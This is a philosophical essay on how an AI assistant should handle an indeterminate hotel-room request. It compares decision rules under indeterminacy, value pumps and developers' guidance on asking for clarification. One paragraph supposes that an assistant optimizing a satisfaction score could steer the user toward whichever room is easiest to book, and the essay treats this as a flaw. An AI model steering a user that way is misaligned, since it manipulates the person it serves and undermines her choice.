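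| Option | Value on S | Value on F |
|---|---|---|
| Book Silent now | 10 | 0 |
| Book Secluded now | 0 | 10 |
| Book Middling now | 7 | 7 |
| Ask, judged by the intention her answer forms | 10 − *c* | 10 − *c* |

Caprice permits an option only if it is best on some admissible reading. On S, booking Silent now beats asking by *c*, and on F, booking Secluded now beats it by the same amount. If S and F are the only admissible readings, Caprice therefore forbids the call unless *c* is zero, even if *c* is only a hundredth of a point. Each reading already favours a particular room, so on either one the answer would not change the booking. Rinard's theory gives the same result.

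Maximin compares the worst cases, which are 0 for Silent, 0 for Secluded, 7 for Middling and 10 − *c* for asking. It recommends the call if *c* is below 3, the same threshold as when her intention is merely unknown. Averaging at even odds gives the same advice. Maximality permits the call below that threshold but doesn't require it, since Silent and Secluded are each at least as good as asking on one reading.

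Caprice is more permissive about asking if an even blend of S and F is also admissible. On that blend, the best room the assistant can book immediately is worth 7, so asking is best if *c* is below 3. Caprice then permits the call but still doesn't require it, because booking immediately is still better on both S and F.

It is awkward for Caprice that it forbids a ten-second call when the readings are few and sharply different, which seems to be when a call would help most. A supporter could reply that the rule concerns only how well each option serves Nadia's present intention, and that other reasons for asking don't appear in the table. (The result belongs to a wider puzzle about delay, which arises whenever something unsettled will be settled later.)

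The second way of counting also has a serious problem. If the assistant mentions only the trains, Nadia says she wants silence, gets Silent, and ends up with a room worth 10. If it mentions only the packed lobby, she gets Secluded, also worth 10. A careful question that describes both rooms scores no better, and scores worse if it takes longer to read. An assistant that maximized this score would have a reason to lead her towards whichever room was easiest to book. The intention she forms can be the right standard for judging the room only if she formed it in an acceptable way.

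### Reasons to ask when there is nothing to find out

The simplest reason to ask is that the choice belongs to Nadia. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, lists what a helpful assistant should attend to, including the user's right to make decisions about matters within their own life. Suppose the assistant could predict with certainty that Nadia would answer "little noise" to a balanced question. If it booked Silent without asking, she would get the same room, but she wouldn't have chosen it. People often object to this even when the result suits them, particularly when the choice affects their health, their money or how other people see them.

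The argument is weaker for trivial choices, because Nadia uses an assistant partly to avoid making every decision herself. She may care about the kind of quiet and be happy to leave the floor, the pillows and the breakfast hour to the assistant. Too many questions can also make her answers less meaningful, since she has hardly chosen Silent if she approves it by reflex. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, warns that users who repeatedly have to confirm trivial actions may get used to confirming everything.

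An answer also settles later acts. If Nadia says she wants little noise, the assistant knows how to choose a restaurant, which room to request if the hotel has to move her, and probably what to book for next year's conference. Suppose *n* later tasks depend on the same distinction, with the same values each time. Judged by her new intention, asking once raises the value of each task, including the current one, from 7 to 10, so it is worthwhile if *c* is below 3(*n* + 1). With four later tasks, the threshold is 15. This assumes she keeps the intention, which people generally do, though she might want silence for a conference and company on holiday.

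Asking can protect both Nadia and the assistant afterwards. If she chose the guesthouse after reading about the railway and the trains then keep her awake, there is a record of what she intended before the bad night. An assistant that asked questions mainly to avoid blame would be tiresome, but the record gives both of them a fairer basis for deciding whether the assistant did its job.

Finally, Nadia may mention ordinary facts in her reply, such as that she has slept badly for a month or that she has to practise a speech aloud. Neither fact shows which kind of quiet she meant when she wrote, but each is relevant to which room would be good for her.

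### Does she report an intention or create one?

Many models of AI assistance, including the game that Benavoli and colleagues analyse, treat a person's answer as a report of something they already know. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue instead that people form and revise their preferences partly by interacting with other people and with technology, so asking about a preference already influences it. Each description seems right for some answers. Nadia's reply reports a choice in the version where she told her colleague, and mostly creates one in the version where she had never considered the difference. A single answer can also do both, by reporting that she wants to be well rested and creating the more specific intention to have a room with little noise.

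According to Kanwal and Tran, some researchers model an unformed preference mathematically as a superposition, a term from quantum physics for a combination of possible states, which collapses into one of them when somebody asks. In such a model, the order of the questions can change the answers, because the first question alters the person's state before the second is asked. This resembles Nadia's case, since she would form a different intention if the assistant mentioned trains before the lobby. But, as with the surveys about Communist reporters, an effect of question order doesn't show that there was no settled view beforehand.

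### How a question produces its answer

Kanwal and Tran review several ways that the form of a question affects the answer. In experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people favoured a medical treatment more when they read how many patients survive it than when they read how many die, although the probabilities were identical. People also express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. If the assistant asks Nadia to rate each room for quietness, she may think mainly about noise, which is easier to rate. If it asks her where she would rather spend three evenings, she may think more about the crowds.

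The time of asking matters too. Hunger and arousal change how impatient people are and how they assess risks, and people who are short of time or attention give more weight to immediate relief. If an assistant calls Nadia while she is in a noisy café, she will probably say she wants silence, and after a day of meetings she may say she can't face another stranger. Both answers would be sincere, and there may be no reason to treat either as the one that shows what she really wants.

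Suggested defaults are less noticeable than leading questions. Suppose the assistant writes, "I'll book the soundproof room unless you'd prefer something else." This works well if Nadia has settled on a kind of quiet. If she wants little noise, she need not reply, and if she wants few people, she has a reason to object. If she has settled on neither, she has no reason to object and will probably accept Silent, just as she would probably have accepted Secluded if the assistant had proposed that. The suggestion is an efficient way to discover a preference she already has, but if she hasn't settled on one, it lets the assistant choose for her.

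OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's defaults as the assistant's "best guess" when nobody has specified a preference. Guessing makes sense if the user has a preference that they haven't mentioned. If Nadia has none, it is less clear what the assistant would be guessing about, unless it is what she will be happy with later. OpenAI also supports defaults because they let people predict what a model will do, and that reason doesn't depend on a hidden preference. A default of "book the compromise and mention it" would be predictable whether or not she had settled on anything.

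The research that Kanwal and Tran review suggests that people's satisfaction with what they chose is a poor test of whether they were asked a good question. After choosing between options, people often come to value the one they chose more and the one they rejected less, especially when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. Nadia would probably leave the hotel satisfied with Silent after a question about trains, or with Secluded after a question about lobbies. Her satisfaction would count in favour of the room, but it wouldn't be evidence that the question was fair.

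### What a fair question looks like

A fair question for Nadia could be: "None of the available rooms is quiet in every way. One is soundproof, but the hotel will be crowded. One is in an empty guesthouse, but trains pass it. A third is fairly quiet and not too busy. Do you prefer one of them, or do you have no preference?" This takes perhaps twenty seconds to read, and its description of the rooms would be informative whichever answer she gave.

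The message names the rooms instead of just asking "Do you mean noise or people?" If Nadia has never separated the two, she may find that abstract question harder than a choice between places she can imagine staying in. The message also gives one advantage and one drawback for each of the two extreme rooms. If it described the crowded lobby but not the railway, the question would in effect be only about the lobby. It includes Middling so that someone who cares about both noise and people doesn't have to pretend to care about only one.

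A "no preference" option keeps Nadia from having to invent an answer. If she had to pick a room, she might pick at random, as Benavoli and colleagues warn, and the assistant would record her choice as a firm intention. The phrase is still ambiguous, since she might use it if the rooms seem equally good to her, if she can't decide, or if she would rather not think about it. The assistant can reasonably book Middling without knowing which she means, because it is a safe room in all three cases, but it shouldn't record her reply as evidence that she finds the rooms equally good.

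No wording removes the asker's influence. Some room has to come first, and Kanwal and Tran conclude from the research they review that a system that structures an interaction is never neutral. A developer with many users can at least measure the effect by showing half of them the soundproof room first and the other half the guesthouse first. Any large difference between the two groups' choices comes from the order. For one user, the assistant can ask whether she would stand by her answer after considering the drawback she hadn't mentioned. Kanwal and Tran want people's preferences to develop without manipulation and in ways those people would endorse on reflection. A question that leads Nadia to think about both trains and lobbies meets this standard better than one that mentions only the trains, even if she chooses the same room either way.

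### Can people put what they want into words?

Asking is useful only if the answer helps the assistant to act, and people don't always describe their preferences well. In an experiment between February and April 2026, Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared what an AI agent can learn from people's words with what it can learn from their choices. They recruited American adults online and analysed the results of 267 of them. Each person chose between two lotteries in each of 13 pairs, wrote instructions for an agent that would choose for them in 13 similar pairs, and then made those 13 choices themselves. Each person received a bonus from one lottery, selected at random from the agents' choices and their own, so they had a reason to write useful instructions.

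An agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of a person's later choices from their first 13 choices alone. Another agent, given only the person's instructions, predicted 71%. Two choices were enough to match the accuracy of the agent given instructions. The result was similar with GPT-5.4.

This gap seems to exist mainly because people find it hard to write instructions. When the researchers had an AI system generate the instructions, the agent that followed them did about as well as the one that saw the choices. The gap also nearly vanished for people whose instructions resembled the generated ones. An assistant could therefore use the rooms Nadia has picked to draft a description of what she wants, then ask her to correct it. But if she has never considered the difference, this draft is a suggested default too, and she may accept whatever it contains.

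People varied widely around the average. About half did better with choices, a quarter with instructions, and a quarter equally well with both. When asked which of the two agents should decide for them, people picked the better one no more often than chance. So asking Nadia whether the assistant should rely on her message or her past bookings probably wouldn't help much. When choices and written instructions conflicted, Claude was more likely than GPT to follow the instructions, so the model used would partly determine which source the assistant followed.

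The experiment treats the later 13 choices as the truth that the agents have to predict. This assumes the unknown case, in which a person has a preference and the agent may or may not get it right. Some of the participants may have been more like Nadia. Suppose someone has a settled preference in a share *s* of the pairs and picks at random in the rest. Even an agent that knew everything about them would on average predict only

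*s* + (1 − *s*)/2

of their choices. This equals 74% if *s* is 0.48. An average of 74% is therefore what perfect agents would achieve if people were undecided about half the pairs, and also what mediocre agents would achieve if people had firm preferences throughout. Asking people the same questions twice would help to separate the two explanations, but the second set of lotteries consisted of altered versions of the first, not exact repeats.

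Unsettled preferences may also have played a part. Some people's choices depend on how certain the prizes are. For example, they may prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so a person who maximizes expected utility would choose the same way in both. Ellis and Huang found that people who showed such patterns more often were harder to predict from their past choices, and especially from their instructions. These people may have had definite preferences that are hard to describe. But a person with no settled way of trading money against risk would also be hard to predict, because neither instructions nor past choices could supply the missing trade-off.

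The agents in this experiment couldn't ask questions, so the results don't show how much a good question would have helped. Ellis and Huang mention a case where one clearly would. A traveller asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, and the agent buys a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover. The traveller already wanted to avoid that but hadn't thought to mention it, so the agent could have found out by asking.

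### What the developers tell their assistants

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* requires the assistant to weigh the harm a wrong guess could do against the trouble a question causes the user, much like the calculation with *c*. The assistant should first try to fill gaps from context or trusted sources, and ask only if it is still uncertain. If the intent remains unclear, it should give "a robust answer or a safe guess" if it can, explain its assumptions, and ask where appropriate. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates to the document in December 2025 and August 2026, but their summaries mention no change to the guidance on asking.

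OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives examples of when an assistant should ask and when it should make an assumption. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the assistant should assume they mean the city in New York and mention that there are others. If a user asks who is on the Giants' roster, it should ask which team they mean, unless it remembers that they support San Francisco. These users know which city or team they mean. Another user, who wants help with a Valentine's card for her husband, may not have decided what kind of card she wants. The assistant should ask her whether the card should be romantic, funny or both, because a generic one would be of little use. That reason applies whether or not she has a particular card in mind, and if she doesn't, the question helps her decide.

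The general rule fits Nadia's case less well. If she has settled on neither kind of quiet, the assistant can't wrongly assume which kind she had in mind, so the rule, applied literally, would never have it ask. Other principles in the *Model Spec* are more useful here. The assistant should minimize bad surprises, prefer steps that it can easily reverse, and act only within limits that the user has agreed to. In one example, a user wants a trip to London with a hotel near Canary Wharf. Before booking, the assistant lists its plan in a single message, including a budget of $4,000 and an assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights, and asks for corrections. A similar message could describe all three of Nadia's rooms and add little to what she already has to read.

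Asking the user to confirm a payment is a weaker safeguard. OpenAI's release notes for November 2026 describe a wallet that lets the company's personal agent pay for purchases such as hotel bookings. Before the agent pays, the user reviews the merchant, the items and the total. This review would catch wrong dates or overspending. It wouldn't show Nadia that an empty guesthouse was available for a similar price, so she would be approving the agent's interpretation of her request without knowing that it had chosen one.

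Anthropic's instructions are less explicit about downsides. Claude should look for "the most plausible interpretation of what its principals want", without assuming too much about what they "really" want, and should "ask for clarification in cases of genuine ambiguity." Anthropic also warns against refusing to help whenever there is doubt, since being unhelpful is never automatically safe. Nadia's message is ambiguous because neither interpretation is more plausible than the other, however much the assistant knows. "Genuine ambiguity" covers both her case and that of a principal who has a definite but unstated intention. The instruction is still sensible in both cases, since asking Nadia is a good idea even if "clarification" is the wrong word when she has no definite intention to clarify.

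Another of Anthropic's examples suggests a way to leave the choice with Nadia. A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words to choose from, so offering only one would interpret the request too literally. Similarly, the assistant could answer Nadia's request for a room by listing the three rooms and their drawbacks. However, OpenAI writes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*, and Anthropic says that Claude's behaviour may not always match its constitution.

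Sometimes Nadia will not answer in time. When a preference remains unclear, the *Model Spec* tells the assistant to make reasonable assumptions while "ensuring acceptability across plausible scenarios" and avoiding significant risks that the user hasn't approved. This favours Middling, which Caprice forbids if S and F are the only admissible readings.

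## May an assistant choose a reading, and must it keep to it?

When nobody can reach Nadia, her assistant still has to book something. Caprice permits Silent, which is best on reading S (little noise), and Secluded, which is best on reading F (few people), but it doesn't specify how to choose between them. It is also unclear whether the choice binds the assistant later, or whether it may book Silent today based on S and then pay to move her to Secluded tomorrow based on F.

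### Choosing at random

Alpha, who is about to enter the Cabinet, has to decide whether to invest for Omega when it is indeterminate whether he is Omega. Suppose a broker makes him the same offer many times, and somebody wipes his memory after each offer. Williams distinguishes four patterns Alpha's answers might follow. He could always invest, always refuse, invest only when Omega's prize is above some threshold, or sometimes invest and sometimes refuse for the same prize.

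If Alpha always refuses, however large the prize, he gives Omega's welfare no weight, which makes sense only if he is not Omega. If he always invests, he acts as if he is Omega, so either way he treats an open question as settled. The threshold pattern looks more sensible, but Williams argues that it fits best with epistemicism or with degrees of truth. A supervaluationist who rejects both theories is left with the inconstant pattern. Williams presents this as a reason to explore inconstancy, not as proof that it is right.

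Caprice allows an assistant to vary its choices but doesn't require it to, since always booking the soundproof room would also satisfy the rule. Williams therefore adds a rule called *Randomize*, which gives each option a chance of being picked equal to the share of readings on which it is best. If S and F are the only admissible readings, the assistant books Silent half the time and Secluded half the time. If every weight on noise from 0.2 to 0.8 is admissible, it books Silent one time in six, Secluded one time in six and Middling four times in six. As with averaging, the result depends on how the assistant counts readings.

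Nadia doesn't clearly gain anything from this. An assistant that always books Silent for people in her position is at least predictable, and nothing about her makes Secluded a better choice. The objection that an assistant that always chooses S acts as if S were the correct reading is a fair point about what the assistant seems to believe, but it doesn't show that anyone gets a worse room.

In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams calls a choice "decision permissible" if it is not determinately wrong. Booking either room meets this standard, so anyone who takes no side between S and F has no grounds to criticize the assistant for booking Silent. But the booking doesn't become right because the assistant made it, and it remains indeterminate whether the assistant should have booked Secluded.

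### The ban on compromise

Caprice forbids compromises that come second on every reading. The case of a patient on the border between life and death shows how far this departs from ordinary caution. Suppose full treatment costs 10 and gives a living patient a benefit of 20, while the cheap, mediocre treatment costs 2 and gives a benefit of 10. A dead patient benefits from neither.

| Treatment | If the patient is alive | If the patient is dead | Average at even odds |
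|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Cheap | 8 | −2 | 3 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Doctors who merely don't know whether the patient is alive should give the cheap treatment if they think the probability is between 0.2 and 0.8. But on Williams's theory, they must not give it if it is indeterminate whether the patient is alive.

Middling is in the same position as the cheap treatment, but they differ in a way the theory doesn't take into account. The cheap treatment is a waste of money on one reading and a poor substitute on the other, so somebody could reasonably see choosing it as avoiding the question. Middling is worth 7 to Nadia on either reading, so she would have no reason to regard it as wasted.

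The ban also covers compromises spread over time, such as a two-night stay with one night in Silent and one in Secluded. On each reading, two nights in the best room for that reading would be better than the split stay, so the theory forbids it. But someone who likes both silence and solitude and can't rank them might well enjoy one night of each.

These cases count against the ban for an assistant whose job is to serve someone well. They count less against applying it to Alpha, because the question in his case is whether he is Omega, and a half-hearted investment leaves him badly off if he isn't.

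### Options that nobody should choose

A different problem affects the options that Williams's theory does permit. Bales (2017), in *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options*, describes Alice, who is about to enter the Cabinet. It is indeterminate whether she is After-Alice, the person who will walk out. She has three options:

- Wealth: After-Alice gets $20,000.
- Pittance: After-Alice gets $1.
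- Generous: After-Alice watches as Alice's brother Bob gets $100,000.

Alice hates Bob and would rather he stayed poor. But if she has to watch him receive money, she values it as much as her own, out of family duty. She doesn't care how much anybody else has. If she is After-Alice, she prefers Generous to Wealth and Wealth to Pittance. If she isn't, Wealth and Pittance are equally good, and both are better than Generous.

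Williams's account permits Pittance, because it ties for best if she isn't After-Alice. But choosing it would be absurd, because Wealth is just as good on one reading and better on the other. Bales calls an option like Pittance *indeterminacy-dominated*. The case is also a problem for an account Bales finds in Rinard's theory, on which there is no fact about whether Pittance is worth choosing. Bales thinks there plainly is such a fact.

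Nadia's assistant could face the same problem. Suppose another empty guesthouse by the railway, where the trains are louder, is worth −3 on S and 10 on F. It ties with Secluded for best on F, so Caprice permits it, although Secluded is better on S. Bales points out that the case also weakens the argument from neutral criticism. A critic who takes no side between S and F can still complain that the assistant passed over a room that was no worse on F and better on S.

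Bales offers two replacements and leaves readers to choose between them. *Modest* keeps Williams's ban on compromise and adds that nobody should choose a dominated option. It permits Silent and Secluded, and it forbids Middling and the louder guesthouse. *Cardinal Hedging* adds up an option's values on all the readings and selects the highest total:

Silent: 10 + 0 = 10; Secluded: 0 + 10 = 10; Middling: 7 + 7 = 14.

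It therefore requires Middling.

Bales also considers a weaker rule that permits hedging by allowing any option that isn't dominated. Bertha's case shows a problem with this rule. She cares only about herself and is due to enter the Cabinet next week. She can have $100 now, have After-Bertha receive $1,000, or have each of them receive $50.01. If Bertha is After-Bertha, the split gives her $100.02, two cents more than taking $100 now. If she isn't, the split costs her $49.99. The rule allows the split because it beats each alternative on one reading, but a possible gain of two cents doesn't justify risking $49.99.

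We can test the three rules on two imaginary rooms, one worth 9.9 on both S and F and the other worth 0.1 on both. If the only alternatives are Silent and Secluded, it seems clear that the assistant should book the first room and not the second. Modest forbids both rooms, and the weaker rule permits both. Cardinal Hedging gets both right, since their totals are 19.8 and 0.2, against 10 for Silent.

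Cardinal Hedging is equivalent to averaging, though, so it has the same drawbacks. These seem acceptable for a hotel booking. Bales accepts that some readings might deserve more weight than others, for instance if After-Alice is very similar to Alice.

### Paying to go round in a circle

Suppose the assistant has booked Silent, worth 10 on S and 0 on F, and can swap to Secluded for a fee worth 1 to Nadia. On F the swap is a good deal, because the value rises from 0 to 9. The next day it can swap back for another fee of 1, and on S that swap is a good deal.

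| Step | Value on S | Value on F |
|---|---|---|
| Book Silent | 10 | 0 |
| Pay 1 to swap to Secluded | −1 | 9 |
| Pay 1 to swap back to Silent | 8 | −2 |

Nadia is now back in her original room and has lost 2 points on either reading. Caprice, applied to one choice at a time, permits each swap. This is a *value pump*, a series of choices that are each defensible alone but together leave her determinately worse off. If the assistant makes each choice independently at even odds, it swaps twice in a quarter of cases. Over 20 offers, it would accept about half and lose her about 10 points in fees, as much as the best room is worth.

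In Williams's version, Alpha invests, and the broker then offers him half his money back if he cancels Omega's riches. If Alpha accepts, he ends up with a mediocre party, worth 5 less on both readings than the good party he could have had by not investing. According to Williams, Ruth Chang found the same structure in choices between values with no exchange rate. Someone who gives to the arts charity today and pays to redirect the money to the homeless tomorrow can lose in the same way.

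Williams suggests judging whole courses of action. Booking Silent and keeping it is best on S, and booking Secluded and keeping it is best on F, but paying for two swaps isn't best on any reading. This rule is sound but hard to follow, since nobody can plan in advance for every choice they might face. Williams therefore proposes a running record of readings, which begins with all the admissible ones. Whenever the assistant acts, it strikes out the readings on which that act wasn't best, and later acts must be best on some reading still on the record. When the assistant books Silent, it strikes out F, and the swap to Secluded isn't best on any remaining reading.

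The record works with random choice too. Suppose every weight on noise from 0.2 to 0.8 is admissible, and after booking a room the assistant has to choose a restaurant. One is hushed but always full, and the other is noisy but nearly empty. The hushed one is better if the weight on noise is above 0.5. If the assistant booked Silent, only weights above 0.7 remain, so it picks the hushed restaurant. If it booked Secluded, it picks the empty one. If it booked Middling, the weights from 0.3 to 0.7 remain, and it picks either at even odds. The overall chance of the hushed restaurant is

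1/6 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/6 × 0 = 1/2,

which is the share of the original range above 0.5. Each choice is as random as before, but the choices now fit together.

However, the order of the choices can matter a great deal. Suppose again that Nadia's limit for noise could lie anywhere between 20 and 100 decibels, and that the 80 possible cut-offs count equally. If the assistant considers a hotel at 91 decibels on its own, it accepts with a chance of 9 in 80, or about 11%. Now suppose it considers hotels in steps of one decibel and has already accepted the one at 90. Only ten cut-offs are consistent with its earlier choices, and nine of them allow 91 decibels, so it accepts with a chance of 90%. The assistant accepts the hotel at 90 decibels only one time in eight, but when it does, it will probably go on to accept a hotel that it would probably have refused on its own.

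Williams uses a similar case with colour patches and thinks it captures the pressure people feel to call the next patch red after calling the last one red. Williams also says that equal counting is a simplification, and that real people often retract their recent verdicts after changing their answer, which the record doesn't allow. The case gives an assistant a reason to compare all the hotels at once.

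The record is also stricter than it needs to be. It stops the assistant from swapping in circles, but it rules out spending one night in each hotel, even though neither unbroken stay is better on both readings. An assistant that only wants to protect Nadia from guaranteed losses could keep a looser record that rules out a step only if it would complete a course of action worse on every reading than another the assistant could have taken.

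### Bookkeeping or making up one's mind

When the assistant strikes out F, it may still regard Nadia's intention as unsettled and use the record only to keep its later actions consistent with its earlier ones. Or it may be making up its mind, so that it now judges that she wanted little noise, although it knows that it reached this judgment arbitrarily. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams defends this second idea, which the 2014 paper calls *mind-making*. On this view, the party member who votes for Mary also judges that words like those at the party count as a promise, and resolves to act accordingly from then on.

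Elga raised a puzzle, in comments on an early version of Williams's 2014 paper, that shows why the difference matters. Suppose only Silent and Secluded are left, and the booking site offers a credit worth 1 to anyone who waits five minutes. Both rooms will still be available, so waiting looks like free money. But the assistant knows that after the wait it will choose at random, so on both readings waiting is worth

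0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 + 1 = 6.

Booking Silent now is worth 10 on S, and booking Secluded now is worth 10 on F. No reading recommends waiting, so the theory forbids it. Yet if the assistant waits and then books Silent, Nadia gets 11 on S and 1 on F, which is better on both readings than booking Silent now. Waiting and then booking Secluded is likewise better on both readings than booking Secluded now.

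One reply is to count "wait, then book Silent" as a single option, worth 11 on S. This solves the simple puzzle, because the assistant can decide now what to do in five minutes. It doesn't solve harder versions, in which waiting leads to a better offer only if some strange event occurs, because ordinary choosers don't have plans for such events. Williams's example is a special session of the United Nations voting on the offer.

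Another reply treats each reading as recommending a complete plan for every situation. The assistant doesn't have to know the whole plan. It only has to act as some plan still on the record recommends, and every such plan begins by taking the credit. This reply fits the bookkeeping interpretation, but Williams thinks it breaks the link between a rational choice and what the chooser believes and wants at the time. Williams also considers a shortcut that gives the same results, which is to calculate the value of waiting on each reading as if the assistant were certain to follow that reading afterwards. On its own this looks like a trick, because the assistant knows the chance of following that reading is only a half.

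Mind-making gives a reason for the shortcut. When people plan, they normally assume that they will act rationally later. On S, rationality requires the assistant to book Silent after the wait, so S assigns probability 1 to its doing so, and waiting is worth 11. On F, waiting is also worth 11, because the assistant will book Secluded. Both readings therefore recommend waiting.

The same assumption explains why the assistant rules readings out. If it has booked Silent and has not ruled out F, F implies that it acted irrationally. To go on believing that it acts rationally, it has to give up F. The drawback is that each reading assigns certainty to the outcome of a choice that the assistant knows to be random. Williams accepts this, arguing that the assumption of rationality works like advance information about how the random choice will turn out.

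None of these replies gives Caprice a reason to permit the ten-second call to Nadia, because waiting for the credit yields 1, whereas calling her has some downside.

### Choosing at random and flipping a coin

Now suppose the site offers the same credit to anyone who lets a fair coin select the room. The coin is worth 6 on both readings, so the theory forbids it, and this time the assistant makes no later choice to which the replies could apply. Waiting and then choosing at random gives Nadia the same chances of the same rooms with the same credit. Yet waiting is worth 11 on both S and F, so it is better than the coin on both readings.

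Williams regards this as a striking prediction of the model, not a mistake. Somebody with two equally good cupcakes can just take one, and it would be odd to advise them to add "flip a coin" to their options, since the flip is worth no more than either cupcake. Choosing at random is a way of choosing, like choosing quickly, whereas flipping a coin is a separate act.

Picking at random and flipping a coin lead to different choices later. If the assistant picks Silent at random, it strikes out F and will refuse to pay for a swap. If it flips a coin and gets Silent, the flip favoured neither reading, so both stay on the record and the assistant may pay 1 to move Nadia to Secluded. Leaving the credit aside, the result is worth −1 on S and 9 on F, which is worse on both readings than booking Secluded at the start.

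For software, choosing a reading differs little from flipping a coin. Language models usually generate text partly by drawing random numbers, so an assistant that writes "Silent" because of such a draw has chosen at random. If it notes the choice and keeps to it, Nadia avoids the wasted fee, whether the choice came from the draw or from a coin.

### Two bets and the case for exact probabilities

In *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) gives a well-known argument that nobody rational should be in this kind of state. He considers someone who is offered two bets on a claim H, one immediately after the other.

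| Bet | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| A | −$10 | +$15 |
| B | +$15 | −$10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 |

The person knows that both offers are coming, cares only about money and learns nothing about H in between. Bet A has a positive expected value if the probability of H is below 0.6, and bet B if it is above 0.4, so anyone with an exact probability will want at least one. But if the person's probabilities for H run from 0.1 to 0.8, a permissive rule such as Caprice allows them to refuse A and then B. They would end up with nothing, when taking both bets would have guaranteed them $5. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would refuse both.

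The unanimity rule has the same weakness when an assistant applies it to one act at a time. Suppose a hotel offers two changes to Nadia's booking, one worth −10 on S and 15 on F, the other worth 15 on S and −10 on F. Each is worse than no change on one reading, so an assistant following better-than-nothing would reject both, although together they would gain her 5 on either reading.

Elga considers several ways to avoid refusing both bets and rejects them all. A strict rule could require people to bet according to the midpoint of their range, here 0.45. A ticket that pays $100 if H is true would then be worth exactly $45 to them, but they had a range because the evidence didn't justify an exact number.

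People could instead narrow their probabilities when they act, so that refusing A rules out everything below 0.6. Elga objects with the example of someone who is unsure about rain and could reasonably wear either a poncho or a suede jacket. On this proposal, wearing the poncho would make them confident that it will rain, although their choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather.

People could also keep their beliefs and plan to accept B if they refuse A. Elga replies by comparing two situations. In one, Sally is offered B after refusing A. In the other, she is offered B without ever having been offered A. Refusing B has the same monetary consequences in both, and she cares only about money, so Elga concludes that rationality can't require her to take B in one situation and not in the other. If she doesn't mind breaking plans, a rule against breaking them is no better than a rule against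 breaking mirrors. Elga thinks the same objection defeats rules that forbid refusing both A and B but allow refusing either one alone.

Some defenders of imprecise probabilities accept that a rational person may refuse both bets. Levi thinks nobody has to use the same probability in two separate decisions. Elga quotes the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld, who had heard that General George Marshall defined a coward as someone who would take neither side of a bet at certain odds. Seidenfeld wasn't sure about the cowardice but was "sure that cowards may be rational."

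Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, argues that Elga hasn't shown that every theory of imprecise probability permits the double refusal. Elga's reasoning directly addresses only one rule, which is a permissive one and values bet A as if there were no bet B, although the person knows that B is coming. Chandler also argues that at least one well-known imprecise rule satisfies a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle, though the most permissive rules violate even that.

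The person's choices depend on whether they look ahead. Suppose they follow maximin, with probabilities for H from 0.1 to 0.8. Taken alone, A has a worst-case expected value of −$5 and B has one of −$7.50, so a short-sighted person refuses both. Someone who looks ahead sees that if they accept A, they will then want B as well, because it turns a possible loss into a certain $5 gain. If they refuse A, they will refuse B too and get nothing, so they accept A and then B.

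The poncho example is a good reason for an assistant to prefer bookkeeping to mind-making. Williams suggests that an agent who makes up its mind gains some evidence, namely that a rational agent acted in a certain way. This might be acceptable for Alpha, who has to live with some view about his own survival. But if Nadia's assistant booked a soundproof room and concluded from this that she had wanted little noise, it would be treating its own arbitrary choice as evidence of what she wanted.

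### Judging each moment separately

Elga's argument about Sally assumes that a person's past choices, by themselves, make no difference to what they ought to do now. Somebody who accepts this could keep imprecise states of mind and give up the demand for consistency instead. Sarah Moss does so in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy* (2015), which argues that what someone ought to do depends on their state of mind at that moment, and that no basic norm of rationality connects what they do or believe at different times. The paper criticizes Williams's theory on that basis. Moss's *Credal Dilemmas* (2015) defends imprecise credences against arguments like Elga's by comparison with moral dilemmas. Somebody torn between two duties can act on one today and change their mind tomorrow, and we don't usually think this makes them irrational.

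This view is plausible for the swaps as well. Once the assistant has paid to move Nadia to Secluded, it cannot recover the fee. If S and F are both still admissible, then according to S the assistant should pay to move her back, and it seems arbitrary for yesterday's decision to stop it from considering S.

But someone still pays for swaps that lead back to the original booking. *Time-slice epistemology for Bayesians* (Cassell, 2025) describes how sceptics about norms across time look for rules about single moments that produce the same results. An assistant can follow such a rule quite easily if it keeps a note. If the note reads "Silent booked on Monday, swaps cost 1, don't swap without new information", then the note is part of the assistant's state of mind on Tuesday, and a rule about Tuesday alone can require the assistant to follow it.

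Sally might ask why she should follow such a note when she cares only about money. An assistant has a better answer than she does, because its developer or principal can choose a policy before any offers arrive. Choosing afresh each time wastes about 10 points over 20 offers, while swapping only for a new reason wastes none. This holds whether or not inconsistency is irrational. Williams makes a similar point: even if rationality doesn't demand consistent sequences of choices, it is useful to know which rules for single choices would produce them.

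### Whose mind does the assistant make up?

Williams's choosers decide questions about their own survival, promises and values, whereas Nadia's assistant would be deciding a question about someone else. Its choice can't settle her intention, so F remains as admissible as before when it books Silent. A neutral critic can't say that she wanted few people, but can still object that the choice was Nadia's and that the assistant should have called her, because this objection doesn't depend on whether S or F is correct. The immunity that Williams describes therefore covers the assistant's choice of room, but not its decision to choose for her.

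The resolutions are also too broad. If the assistant judged, as Williams's party member does, that words like these count as a request for little noise, it would be deciding what "quiet" means for everyone who sends such a message. It needs only a separate record for each principal, which should state only what the assistant did, not what the person wanted. Otherwise the assistant could treat a random choice it made this year as Nadia's known preference for next year's conference.

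An AI system may also work in many sessions at once, and the copies may not share a memory. One copy books Nadia into Silent on Monday, and on Tuesday another copy, which can't see the booking's history, pays to move her to Secluded. A third may pay to move her back. Each choice is defensible, but Nadia would have paid for two swaps. Five copies choosing independently at even odds would all follow the same reading only one time in 16. Disagreement does no harm if one copy picks the room and the others pick restaurants, but it is expensive if they can undo one another's work. A note attached to the booking would prevent these losses, as long as every copy reads it before changing anything.

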